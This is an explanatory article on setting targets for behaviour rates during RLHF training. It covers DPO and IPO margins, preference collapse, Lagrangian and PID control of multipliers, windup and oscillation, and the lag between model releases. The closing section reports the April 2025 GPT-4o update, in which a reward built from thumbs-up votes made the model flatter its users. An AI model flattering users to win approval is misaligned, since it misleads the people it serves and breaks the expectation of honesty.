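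GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and no person judged its replies. Moskovitz and colleagues chose their quality measure because it fell when either reward went too high, not because it reflected what people prefer. The experiment therefore shows that targets can prevent this decline where it occurs, but not how often it occurs in practice. All the methods also need some access to the true measure of quality, to find the targets or to choose the weights.

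### Margins with and without a target

Among the methods that train directly on pairs of answers, IPO (identity preference optimisation) has a target for the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, while DPO does not. With h for this margin, which starts at zero, their losses for one pair are

DPO: L = −ln σ(βh)

IPO: L = (βh − ½)²

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The IPO loss appears in this form in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). Gradient descent widens the margin with a force equal to the negative slope of the loss:

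DPO: β/(1 + e^(βh))

IPO: 2β(½ − βh)

| Margin h (nats) | Force under DPO (β = 0.1) | Force under IPO (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.027 | −0.100 |
| 20 | 0.012 | −0.300 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | −0.900 |

DPO's force never reaches zero, while IPO's reverses at h = 1/(2β), here 5 nats.

This difference matters most when one answer always wins. Suppose the preferred answer wins a share q of the comparisons, so that the other answer wins the rest. Setting the average force to zero gives the margin at which each method settles:

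DPO: h = ln[q/(1 − q)]/β

IPO: h = (q − ½)/β

With β = 0.1, an answer that wins 90% of the time gets a margin of 22 nats under DPO and 4 under IPO. At 99%, the margins are 46 and 4.9. At 100%, DPO's margin is infinite for any β, while IPO's is 5. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports the resulting argument for IPO, that DPO fits nearly unanimous preferences at the expense of the KL constraint. Unanimous preferences are common because a pair that only one person has judged counts as a 100% win for the chosen answer.

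*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives DPO and IPO from one objective, which rewards an answer with some function of its chance of beating another answer. DPO uses the log-odds, which grow without limit as the chance approaches 1, while IPO uses the chance itself, which can't exceed 1. In a simple simulated choice problem that the survey describes, DPO was prone to overfitting, which IPO could avoid.

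A finite margin can still be large. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, a margin of 5 nats makes one 148 times as likely as the other, a split of 99.3% to 0.7%.

The margin is also measured relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach IPO's target exactly and still prefer the rejected answer. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by 8 nats, a model trained to a margin of 5 nats still favours it by 3.

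Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, see the same weakness in DPO, whose loss can fall while the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability. They conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives whenever the reference model is far enough off for this to happen. That conclusion is too strong, because both methods settle at the same margin when each pair has enough judgements, although DPO does not settle at any margin when each pair has only one.

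Their remedy subtracts an extra amount from βh in DPO's loss, so the model must widen the margin further to reach the same loss. This acts more like a floor than a target, because the loss still never pushes the margin back down. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational answers, their version of Llama 3 8B had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. IPO, which does set a target for the margin, had only 20.4%, so such a target evidently doesn't guarantee better answers.

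### How 60% becomes 98%

For some questions, the right target is a proportion. Suppose people prefer tea to coffee by 60% to 40%, and a user asks the model to suggest a drink. If the reward model has learned this preference exactly, its scores for the two suggestions differ by ln(60/40), or 0.41 points. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the reference model's odds of tea over coffee by 1.5^(1/β).

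| Tea suggestions in the reference model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

The reward model is accurate in all nine combinations, but only an even-handed reference model with β = 1 reproduces the 60%. A small β exaggerates the majority's preference, and a lopsided reference model passes on its bias.

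Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. Without any penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the model to give only the majority's answer. They trace the collapse that occurs with a KL penalty to the reference model. If the reference model gives an answer almost no probability, an ordinary reward gap can't make that answer common. When they drew two answers to each prompt, the reference model often gave nearly all of the pair's probability to one of them, possibly because the answers differed in length. They also show that replacing KL with a related divergence doesn't remove the bias.

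Their alternative, preference matching, aims for probabilities proportional to e^r, which reproduces the 60/40 split for tea and coffee. To get there, it replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y) for each answer:

maximise E[r(y) − ln π(y)]

By the same argument as for the KL penalty, r − ln π must be the same for every answer at the best solution, so π is proportional to e^r. The average bonus is the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of their variety. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other bonus that depends only on an answer's probability makes π proportional to e^r, apart from terms that leave the solution unchanged.

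The bonus does not distinguish sensible variety from nonsense. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows an enormous number of meaningless texts, and each gets some probability even if its reward is low. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, the model's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so the output was close to gibberish.

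They therefore limited the bonus to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference model and kept a KL penalty for the rest. To test this, they drew pairs of answers and measured the KL divergence between the language model's and the reward model's probabilities for the two answers. The average fell from 2.23 nats with ordinary RLHF to 1.57 with their method for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

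These are substantial improvements, but the match is still poor. Turning a 60/40 preference into 98/2 is a divergence of only 0.43 nats, and Llama's average divergence is more than three times that. Its answers grew from 108 tokens to 254, and its perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6.

Matching the proportions of raters' preferences isn't always desirable. Xiao and colleagues intend it for questions of opinion or taste, since a model should not give a false answer 40% of the time because 40% of raters preferred it. Even on questions of taste, a 60/40 split between tea and coffee could mean that 40% of people firmly prefer coffee, or that everyone slightly prefers tea but sometimes chooses coffee. Single comparisons from different people can't distinguish between these cases, and reproducing the split makes much more sense in the first.

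### Fixing the rate and solving for the tilt

Preference matching takes its proportions from the raters, whereas in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) the developers choose the proportions themselves. They might require that all of a model's texts be about sports and that 50% of them mention a female character. The method then searches for the distribution that meets these requirements and is closest to the original model in KL divergence.

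When the requirements are rates such as this 50%, the solution has the same exponential form as that of the KL-penalised objective:

p(x) ∝ a(x) · exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …)

Here, a is the original model, φᵢ(x) is 1 if text x shows behaviour i and 0 if not, and λᵢ is the strength of the tilt towards that behaviour. In RLHF, the reward gap divided by β corresponds to λ, and the rate of the behaviour results from it. Khalifa and colleagues instead start from the rate and calculate λ.

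Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts from the original model mention a female character. Giving each of these a weight of 4 raises their total weight to 800, the same as the other 800 texts, so the weighted rate is 50%. The required λ is therefore ln 4, or 1.39. With several requirements, the λs can't be calculated this way, so a program adjusts them together until the weighted rates are close to their targets.

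A separate λ for each behaviour can meet two targets at once, which early stopping and a single KL target could not do in the earlier example. The developers wanted to raise the share of replies that end with a follow-up question from 10% to 30%, and the share that recommend further reading from 5% to 20%. If the two behaviours are independent in the original model, λ = 1.35 for questions and λ = 1.56 for reading meet both targets exactly.

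The λs define the target distribution but don't provide a model that can generate text from it. To train one, Khalifa and colleagues sample texts, weight each by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the model that generated it, and train on the weighted texts. Whenever the model being trained approximates the target better than the model supplying the texts, it replaces that model as the source.

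Korbak and colleagues argue that, in general, choosing a target and training the model to reach it should be separate steps, because developers can then tell a badly chosen target from a failure to reach a good one. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), shows that RLHF is a special case of this approach and extends it to tasks with prompts, such as summarisation.

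Neither step is exact in practice. Khalifa and colleagues stop adjusting the λs once the sum of the squared errors in the rates falls below 0.01. For a single behaviour, this allows an error of up to ten percentage points. The training that follows can add more error, so a team still needs to measure how often the behaviour occurs in the finished model. Rare behaviours are harder to target, because a sample of 1,000 texts may contain only one or two examples to reweight.

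### Solving for the multiplier in advance

ξ-PPO adjusts its multipliers while the model is changing, which can make both oscillate. If the rewards are already known and the best solution has a formula, a program can find the multiplier before any training begins.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, maximise one reward, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the average of a second reward above a floor. For any multiplier λ, the best model is

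π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp[(r₁(y) + λr₂(y))/η]

where η is the strength of the KL penalty. As λ increases, the average of r₂ rises at a rate equal to its variance, averaged over prompts, divided by η. A variance can't be negative, so a larger λ never lowers the average. If λ = 0 does not meet the floor, the program can simply search for the λ that does.

Their experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 74,000 training examples and 7,000 test examples. Each example has a prompt, two recorded answers, and labels for which answer is safer and which is more helpful. From these labels they estimated a safety reward, which they maximised, and a helpfulness reward, to which the floor applied. They set the floor 70% of the way from the reference model's average helpfulness to the highest average possible with these answers.

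| Average score | Reference model, training data | Solution, training data | Solution, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (floor: −0.6473) | −0.8867 | −0.6479 | −0.6287 |
| Safety | −1.8997 | −1.6034 | −1.6044 |

On the training data, helpfulness was 0.0006 points below the floor, or 0.25% of the required rise. On the test data, it was 0.0186 points above the floor.

This precision is possible because the problem is small. For each prompt, the program only had to divide probability between two recorded answers, and it could calculate every average exactly. A language model can write any text, so a team would have to estimate the averages from samples and then train the model to approximate the solution. The scores also come from the same estimated rewards that the program optimised. To allow for errors in those rewards, Latham and Moharrami propose raising the floor by an upper bound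 on the error, which guarantees the true floor with high probability if the reward has the simple form that the theory assumes.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, applied the same idea to free-form text. They set a ceiling on the average cost of the answers, where cost is harmfulness as scored by a cost model, and used a small set of prompts to search for the multiplier λ. They then used best-of-n sampling, with reward − λ · cost as the score. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values let the average cost exceed the ceiling, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

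When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, however, its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were almost the same at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the specialised models, as if it were rating overall quality. They may be right, but a team that trusted this judge would conclude that the multiplier had hardly changed anything, even though the measured cost was where it should be.

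### Choosing the number

All of these methods need a target number from outside the training process. If the aim is the highest quality and someone can measure quality, a search can find that number. A search can't settle questions such as how many replies should end with a follow-up question unless people can say which overall rate they prefer, and comparisons of single replies don't contain that information. Latham and Moharrami describe their 70% figure as a fraction of the available improvement, not as an independently justified standard.

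A target on a reward score is even harder to justify, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding one point to every helpfulness score would leave those differences unchanged, but it would put the reference model above the floor of −0.6473 without any training. Latham and Moharrami point out that requiring an improvement over the reference model avoids this problem. A target on a behaviour rate also avoids it, because 30% means the same thing under any reward model.

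As with any controller, training controls only the measured value, and here only its average over prompts. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee does not apply to single prompts or to a different mix of prompts. Suppose half of a model's prompts are requests for facts, where 2% of its replies end with a question, and half are requests for advice, where 18% do. A single λ that raises the overall rate from 10% to 30% produces a rate of 9% for facts and 51% for advice. The developers may want that difference, but getting 30% for both would take a separate target and λ for each kind of prompt. If requests for advice later grow to 80% of all prompts, the overall rate will rise to 43%, although the model hasn't changed.

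## Adaptive penalties that oscillate, and how they are damped

When a team can't calculate a multiplier in advance, it has to adjust the multiplier during training. The adaptive KL penalty does this, as do the methods that hold a reward at its proxy point. An adjustable penalty and gradient descent together follow the equation for a weight on a spring, so a behaviour they control can overshoot in the strict engineering sense.

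### Why the penalty and the model swing

Suppose training has settled on a customer-service model that gives a voucher in 40% of conversations, and the company wants 30%. Write x for the voucher rate in percentage points. Let f(x) = 0.1(x − 40)² be the loss from moving the rate away from 40%, and let g(x) = x − 30 be the constraint error. Training now minimises f + λg and adjusts the multiplier λ at the same time:

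dx/dt = −f′ − λg′

dλ/dt = αg

Here f′ and g′ are slopes with respect to x, and α is the multiplier's learning rate. The second equation makes λ equal to α times the accumulated error, which is integral control.

Stooke and colleagues take the next step from Platt and Barr, who analysed a neural system learning under a constraint in 1988. Differentiate the first equation with respect to time, then replace dλ/dt with αg:

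d²x/dt² + A · dx/dt + αg′ · g = 0, with A = f″ + λg″

Near the limit, g is approximately g′ times the distance from it, so this is the standard second-order equation. Matching the terms gives

ω = √α · |g′| and ζ = A/(2√α · |g′|)

The friction A comes from the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly resistance to the penalty grows as the penalty moves the model away from the rate it would otherwise have. Platt and Barr proved that the system converges if A is positive (or, with many weights, if the matrix that replaces it is positive definite), but noted that the system tends to oscillate as it converges.

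In the voucher example, A = 0.2 and g′ = 1. If α = 0.25, the damping ratio is 0.2. Training had settled at 40% and λ starts at zero, so the system starts at rest and the overshoot formula applies exactly. It gives an overshoot of 53% of the ten-point change. The voucher rate falls to 24.7%, climbs back to 32.8%, and keeps swinging by smaller amounts.

Holding the rate at 30% takes a multiplier λ of 2. But λ grows as long as the rate is above 30%, so it peaks at about 5.5 just as the rate falls to that target. The penalty is then nearly three times as strong as needed, and it starts to weaken only once the rate is too low. By the time the rate climbs back to 30%, λ has fallen to about 0.2, which is far too weak. The penalty always lags the error by a quarter of a cycle, and Stooke and colleagues saw this lag in their training runs.

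### Adding friction

A slower multiplier would avoid the overshoot. With α = 0.01, the damping ratio is 1 and the rate never drops below 30%, but it takes a long time to reach that level. Stooke and colleagues note that proofs of convergence for this kind of training have relied on a slow multiplier, which can leave a model violating its limit for many updates.

They instead add a proportional term, so that the multiplier also responds to the present error:

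λ = α ∫ g dt + k · g

If we repeat the derivation, the friction gains a term k(g′)² and nothing else changes. With k = 0.5, both A and the damping ratio rise from 0.2 to 0.7.

| α | k | Damping ratio | Lowest voucher rate | Time until the rate stays within one point of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 | 24.7% | 21 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 30% | 39 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 29.5% | 5 |

The last row's overshoot is just under 5%, assuming that λ still starts at zero, so that the new term responds only to later changes in the error. If the term responds to the full ten-point error at once, as in the published algorithm, the first push is harder and the rate dips to 28.9%. That is an overshoot of 11%, still far less than 53%.

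### The robot experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested their method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated worlds in which robots move towards goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. With integral control alone, the cost oscillated or overshot its limit in most of the worlds. In one of the harder tasks, adding a proportional term removed the oscillation and overshoot at all four cost limits they tried, and the robots still earned good rewards.

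One of their results seems to contradict the formula for the damping ratio, which predicts less damping for a larger α. In the experiments, raising α made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared. This is probably because the robots start out untrained, and the cost rises as they learn to pursue their goals. The multiplier therefore has to counteract a push from the reward, whereas in the voucher example it has to move a settled model to a new target. In the one-dimensional equation, raising α from 0.25 to 1 halves the damping ratio, but it also reduces the largest error caused by a new, steady push by 43%, because the penalty catches up sooner.

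A very fast multiplier jumped between extremes, so a robot alternated between learning almost entirely from the reward and almost entirely from the cost. This reduced its long-term reward. With proportional and integral control, the penalty stayed fairly steady and the reward remained high.

A derivative term, which raises the penalty while the cost is rising, prevented overshoot in the experiments and slowed the approach to the limit. In the one-dimensional equation, however, it adds inertia rather than friction, and a coefficient of 1 would lower the damping ratio in the voucher example from 0.2 to 0.14. The term helps when the reward drives the cost up because it raises the penalty before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues let the term act only when the cost rises and caution that derivative control may be prone to instability.

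The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the training dynamics as dividing all the controller's gains by ten. A controller may therefore become too weak when a team switches to a reward model whose scores are more spread out. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by scaling the cost's gradient to the same size as the reward's. In one environment, their learning curves were then nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

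### A limit on vouchers

The voucher example resembles an experiment at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to handle complaints about late, damaged or missing food. At each turn, the model could continue the conversation or issue a voucher. The target was to issue vouchers in no more than 30% of conversations.

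Another language model simulated the customers, using profiles drawn from real service records. At the end of each conversation, it rated the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. The reward combined this rating with scores for the quality of each turn and subtracted λ for a voucher. This setup is closer to preference training than the robot experiments are, because a model's judgements stand in for people's.

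The experimenters compared four ways of setting λ for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Penalty on vouchers | Voucher rate | Customer satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Simple adaptive update | 34.5% | Shown only in a chart |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| PID | 30.8% | 2.74 |

Gao and colleagues report that the voucher rate oscillated under the simple update before settling at 34.5%. If the multiplier λ had kept accumulating the error, the rate could not have settled there, because λ would have kept growing as long as the rate exceeded 30%. The run may have ended too soon, the simple update may not have been full integral control, or the rate may have been different in training, where a different model played the customers.

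The fixed penalty reduced vouchers more than necessary and gave the lowest of the three stated satisfaction values. The chosen penalty was too large, and a smaller fixed one might have brought the voucher rate close to 30%. An adaptive penalty has the advantage of finding a suitable value during the run.

The evidence that PID control beat the simple update is fairly weak. Each method was tested three times on 80 simulated customers. If the 240 conversations were independent, each measured rate would typically be off by about three percentage points, so a gap of 3.7 points could easily be chance. The 14.2-point gap between no penalty and the fixed penalty is much harder to explain by chance. The satisfaction scores are also close. PID beat no penalty by 0.14 points, but its own score had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the three tests.

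The voucher rate followed the target when the experimenters changed it, which is better evidence that the setpoint worked. The rate stabilised at about 28% with a limit of 30%, and at about 20% with a limit of 20%. In both runs it started high, fell sharply as the penalty rose, and then gradually increased again. In the 20% run, a second spike in the penalty at around step 70 pushed the rate back down, so even PID control did not fully damp the oscillation.

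The published formula may help to explain this:

new λ = old λ + K_P · e + K_I · Σe + K_D · Δe

where e is the voucher rate minus its limit, Σe the sum of past errors and Δe the latest change in the error. Stooke and colleagues calculate λ afresh from the three terms, but this rule adds them to the previous λ. Since λ is then already a running sum, the term labelled proportional acts as integral control, and the one labelled derivative acts as proportional control. The term labelled integral becomes a sum of sums, which tends to make oscillation worse. If the program follows the printed formula, its damping comes from the derivative term, although Gao and colleagues credit the other two.

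The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of 30.8% comes from the harder of two tests. In the easier test, which had more cooperative customers, it issued vouchers in 34.6% of conversations, which is farther from the limit, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. A 14-billion-parameter model stayed below the limit in both tests, at 27.5% and 28.7%.

### Holding a model's variety at a target

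*EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied proportional-integral control to the entropy of a model's word choices. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy, and a model that always writes much the same answer has little chance of discovering a better one. The target in the main experiments was 0.1 nats per token, or a typical probability of about 90% for each token the model chooses.

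They control entropy by changing how much the model learns from right and wrong answers. In their theory, reinforcing right answers lowers entropy, because it concentrates probability on responses that are already likely. Penalising wrong answers spreads probability out again. The method multiplies the weight of right answers by 1 + a and that of wrong answers by 1 − a, where

a = K_p · e + K_i · Σe

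and e is the current entropy minus the target. If entropy is too high by 0.2 and K_p = 1, the proportional term alone gives right answers a weight of 1.2 and wrong answers a weight of 0.8. In practice, the method reweights only tokens to which the model gives a probability above 95%, since these have the largest effect on entropy.

Proportional control alone can fail when training is off-policy, meaning that an older copy of the model wrote the responses. The mismatch between the two copies adds a push D to the entropy at every step:

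e(t+1) = e(t) − C · a + D

where C is how strongly the weights affect entropy. At a steady level, C · a must equal D. With proportional control only, a = K_p · e, so the error has to settle at

e = D/(C · K_p)

Suppose D = −0.005, C = 0.1 and K_p = 1. The entropy settles at 0.05 instead of 0.1, because it takes an error of −0.05 to produce the correction that cancels the push. A room under proportional control settles below its setpoint on a cold day for the same reason.

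An integral term removes this error by supplying the whole correction of −0.05. With K_i = 0.01, the sum of past errors settles at −5. In the off-policy experiment, only the version with the integral term held entropy at its target.

Yang and colleagues also prove that proportional control is enough when the current model writes the responses. But the proof assumes that entropy would stay constant at the target if right and wrong answers had equal weight. In their experiments, entropy kept falling when nothing controlled it. If it still tends to fall at the target under equal weights, proportional control will leave an error in this case too.

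Accuracy improved along with the control of entropy. In off-policy training, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 49.3% on six mathematics tests without the controller, 52.2% with proportional control and 54.7% with both terms. In on-policy training, it averaged 58.7% with the full method and 55.2% without it.

EntroPIC trains on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, not on preferences. Its theory assumes that every right answer earns the same reward and every wrong answer the same lower one, whereas a preference reward model gives each response its own score. Someone must also choose the target entropy, which Yang and colleagues say has to suit the model and the task.

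### Multipliers that stay high too long

Even a multiplier with well-chosen gains can respond late because of how a program stores and updates it. For example, a team may use the same optimiser for the multiplier as for the model, and many optimisers use momentum. Suppose momentum is 0.9 and the behaviour has exceeded its limit by a constant amount for a long time, then drops below the limit by the same amount. The multiplier keeps rising for six updates after the drop and takes about 14 in total to return to its value at the drop. Without momentum, it would start to fall immediately.

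Squashing functions cause a longer delay. To keep a multiplier between 0 and 1, a program can store an unbounded number z and use λ = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If it updates z by following the gradient through this function, each change in z is proportional to λ(1 − λ), the same factor that slows a behaviour rate near 0 or 100%. Lowering λ to 0.5 then takes about 17 times as long from 0.9975 as from 0.95, although the starting penalties are almost equally strong. During the delay, the model continues to train under a penalty that is no longer needed.

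The opposite fault can occur if the program stores the logarithm of λ. Suppose a model stays 0.2 points within its limit for 100 updates, and each update changes log λ by half the error. The multiplier shrinks by a factor of about 22,000. If the model then exceeds the limit by 0.2 points, the multiplier takes another 100 updates to return to its original value.

Both faults are forms of windup, because the stored value keeps moving after it has stopped usefully affecting the penalty. The simplest remedy is to limit the stored value itself. Stooke and colleagues never let their accumulated error fall below zero, so a long period of compliance does not delay the penalty's return. The formula in the Meituan experiment keeps λ between 0 and 5 but does not limit the sum of past errors, which can still wind up.

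### Optimistic updates

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses optimisation theory to address oscillation in RLHF that maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping another, such as safety, above a threshold. Training is a kind of game in which updates to the model raise the objective and updates to the multiplier lower it.

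In the simplest such game, the objective is the product of the two players' numbers, and nothing damps the motion. If both players take small gradient steps at the same time, they circle the solution and gradually spiral outwards. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, or 64% after 100 steps. The average position over the run still approaches the solution, but this is little help to a developer who releases the final model.

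Li and colleagues also give a small example closer to RLHF. A model chooses between two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, but may give the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it exactly 30% of the time, so the best solution is to keep the reference model unchanged, with a multiplier of 1 to cancel the incentive to give the first answer more often.

The friction in this example comes from the KL penalty. Li and colleagues use natural gradients, which measure a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Near the solution, with equal learning rates for the model and the multiplier, the damping ratio is therefore

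ζ = β/(2√(p(1 − p)))

where β is the strength of the KL penalty and p the behaviour rate. With their values of β = 0.05 and p = 0.3, the damping ratio is only about 0.05. With simultaneous steps of 0.6, the size they used, the swings grow by about 2% per step. A KL penalty twenty times as strong would raise the damping ratio above 1, but it would also hold the model much closer to its reference on every other behaviour.

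Optimistic updates stabilise the system without a stronger KL penalty. The method first predicts where the model and the multiplier will be after the next step, then uses that prediction to make the update. In the example, optimistic updates converged, while ordinary ones kept oscillating. Li and colleagues prove that the final model approaches the best solution if the model can represent any set of probabilities and the program can calculate every average exactly. For a real neural network, they prove that the final model comes within some distance of the best one its weights can represent, a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

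For language models, they implement the multiplier's half of the method by replacing the current error g(t) with 2g(t) − g(t−1). This can be rewritten as

g(t) + [g(t) − g(t−1)]

The first part sums over the run to the accumulated error. The second part sums to the current error minus the initial one, because the intermediate errors cancel. The optimistic multiplier is therefore a proportional-integral controller with equal gains per step, applied to log λ, so two quite different theories lead to almost the same remedy for oscillation.

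This version of the optimistic method was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model, with public reward and cost models for helpfulness and safety. It met the safety limit and scored higher on average for both helpfulness and safety than ordinary updates. However, the step sizes were deliberately set large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The experiment shows that optimism makes training more robust to such settings, but not that it improves a run whose step sizes are already suitable. The evaluation also used the same reward and cost models as the training.

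### Several limits and changing conditions

The calculations so far use one multiplier and one limit. A team that limits vouchers, refusals and response length will usually have three multipliers, and a change in one behaviour may affect the others.

Suppose four limits all act on the same behaviour in the same way, with one update per unit of time and the multiplier gains from the voucher example. With a single limit, the curvature of the loss and the proportional term together remove 70% of the error at each update. With all four, the combined correction is 220% of the error, so the error changes sign and grows by 20%, even before the integral terms act. Dropping the proportional terms wouldn't solve this, because four integral terms alone would halve the damping ratio from 0.2 to 0.1. Gains that suit each limit separately can therefore fail when the limits interact, and the range of gains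 that works for all of them together may be narrow.

Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, report this kind of instability in robot simulations. A ball, a car and a drone had to follow a circular path without leaving a boundary or breaking speed limits. Lim and Yoo trained some of the robots with PPO and PID-style multipliers, updated in the style of Stooke and colleagues. These runs were unstable and the robots did not reliably follow the circle, so later tests omitted this combination. The multipliers worked better with an optimiser that restricts each update more strictly, but the robots still kept to the limits less consistently as the limits became tighter.

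Lim and Yoo did not vary the PID gains separately in these comparisons, so poor tuning could be part of the reason. They argue that combining several costs into one weighted sum hides the direction in which each cost pulls. Two costs may cancel each other and leave almost no correction, or reinforce each other and make the correction too strong.

At each update, LOCU, the proposed alternative, estimates how small changes in the weights would affect the reward and every cost. It converts the resulting gradients into a set of perpendicular directions, then looks for the step that raises the reward most without breaking any limit. If the model already exceeds some limits, the step reduces those violations while trying to stay within the limits the model still meets. LOCU has no slowly changing multipliers and accumulates nothing from one update to the next, so it has no integral term to wind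 up.

LOCU stayed within all the limits in the circle tasks, and on the ball and drone it earned the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limits. But its guarantees hold only for small steps, and Lim and Yoo have no proof that repeated steps lead to the best solution. The method also must calculate a separate natural gradient for the reward and for each cost. This requires many passes through the network, which would take a lot of computation for a large language model. Lim and Yoo tested the method only on robots.

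Even a single, well-tuned multiplier may control the rate poorly if conditions keep changing during the run. In the voucher example, suppose the mix of complaints varies in a regular cycle, making the pull towards vouchers rise and fall by 0.4 points per unit of time. If the cycle lasts about 126 time units, the multiplier has time to adjust, and the voucher rate stays within 0.1 points of 30%. If the cycle lasts 12.6 units, which is the controller's natural period, the rate moves 2 points above and below 30%. This is resonance, the same effect that lets small, well-timed pushes move a playground swing a long way.

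The proportional term reduces these swings from 2 points to about 0.6. Changing α moves the resonance to a faster or slower cycle but doesn't remove it. A team that alternates prompt types in a fixed order could therefore create an oscillation that random mixing would avoid. It could check by changing the length of the cycle and seeing whether the size of the swings changes.

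## Corrections from one model release to the next

Once a model is in use, its developers adjust it themselves. They read complaints and usage data, change the rewards or the training data, and release a new version. Unlike most training runs, this slow loop has at least a rough target, and developers can learn from complaints which side of it the model is on. Because work on the next version often starts before anyone understands the faults of the last one, the loop also has a delay and can therefore overshoot in the strict sense.

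### A correction based on old measurements

Let e be the gap between a behaviour and its target, and suppose each release removes half of the error that the developers last measured. If the measurement is fresh, an error of 1 falls to 0.5 and then 0.25, and it never changes sign. Now suppose the measurement is always one release old:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k · e(t−1), with k = 0.5

If the previous release also had an error of 1, the error goes 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0. The third value is on target, but the next correction is still based on the 0.5 measured one release earlier. If the fault was flattery, the model then becomes too blunt, and complaints about bluntness take a further release to have any effect.

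To find out when this happens in general, try a solution of the form e(t) = z^t. It has to satisfy z² − z + k = 0, so

z = (1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2

When k is at most a quarter, both solutions for z are real and lie between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks without oscillating. Above a quarter, z is complex and the error oscillates around zero. The magnitude of z is then √k, so the oscillations die out if k is below 1, persist if it is 1, and grow if it is above 1. The same thresholds apply to gradients that are one step old within a run.

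| Share of measured error removed | Age of measurement | Largest overshoot | Corrections until the error stays below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fresh | None | 4 |
| 25% | One release | None | 6 |
| 50% | One release | 25% | 6 |
| 80% | One release | 76% | 20 |
| 100% | One release | 100% | Never |

If the measurements are one release old, removing a quarter of the error with each release reaches the target as soon as removing half does, and without the overshoot. If they are two releases old, oscillation begins when each release removes 15% of the error, and it no longer dies out when each removes 62%.

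Developers set k only indirectly, by changing the rewards or the data, and they have to guess how much a change will affect the behaviour. If the change has three times the intended effect, a planned correction of 50% becomes 150%, which overshoots even when the measurements are up to date. An overly strong correction flips the error's sign at every release, whereas a delay tends to leave the behaviour on the wrong side of the target for several releases in a row.

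### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

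Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.4 points less than a frank one, and three changes each shift the gap by 0.15 points in favour of flattery. The frank answer still scores higher after any one or two of these changes, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.05 points, so training that had been reducing flattery would now increase it.

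OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched it.

Those reactions were a poor check on this fault. The A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things, and the new reward came from the same kind of votes. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their votes will do well in a test that counts them.

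The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Sycophancy rose and fell within a week, but it fell because of a rollback, not a feedback correction like the one in the small model. A rollback doesn't require estimating the size of the error, and it can't overshoot the version it restores. A biased reward, which the launch tests failed to detect, better explains the rise.

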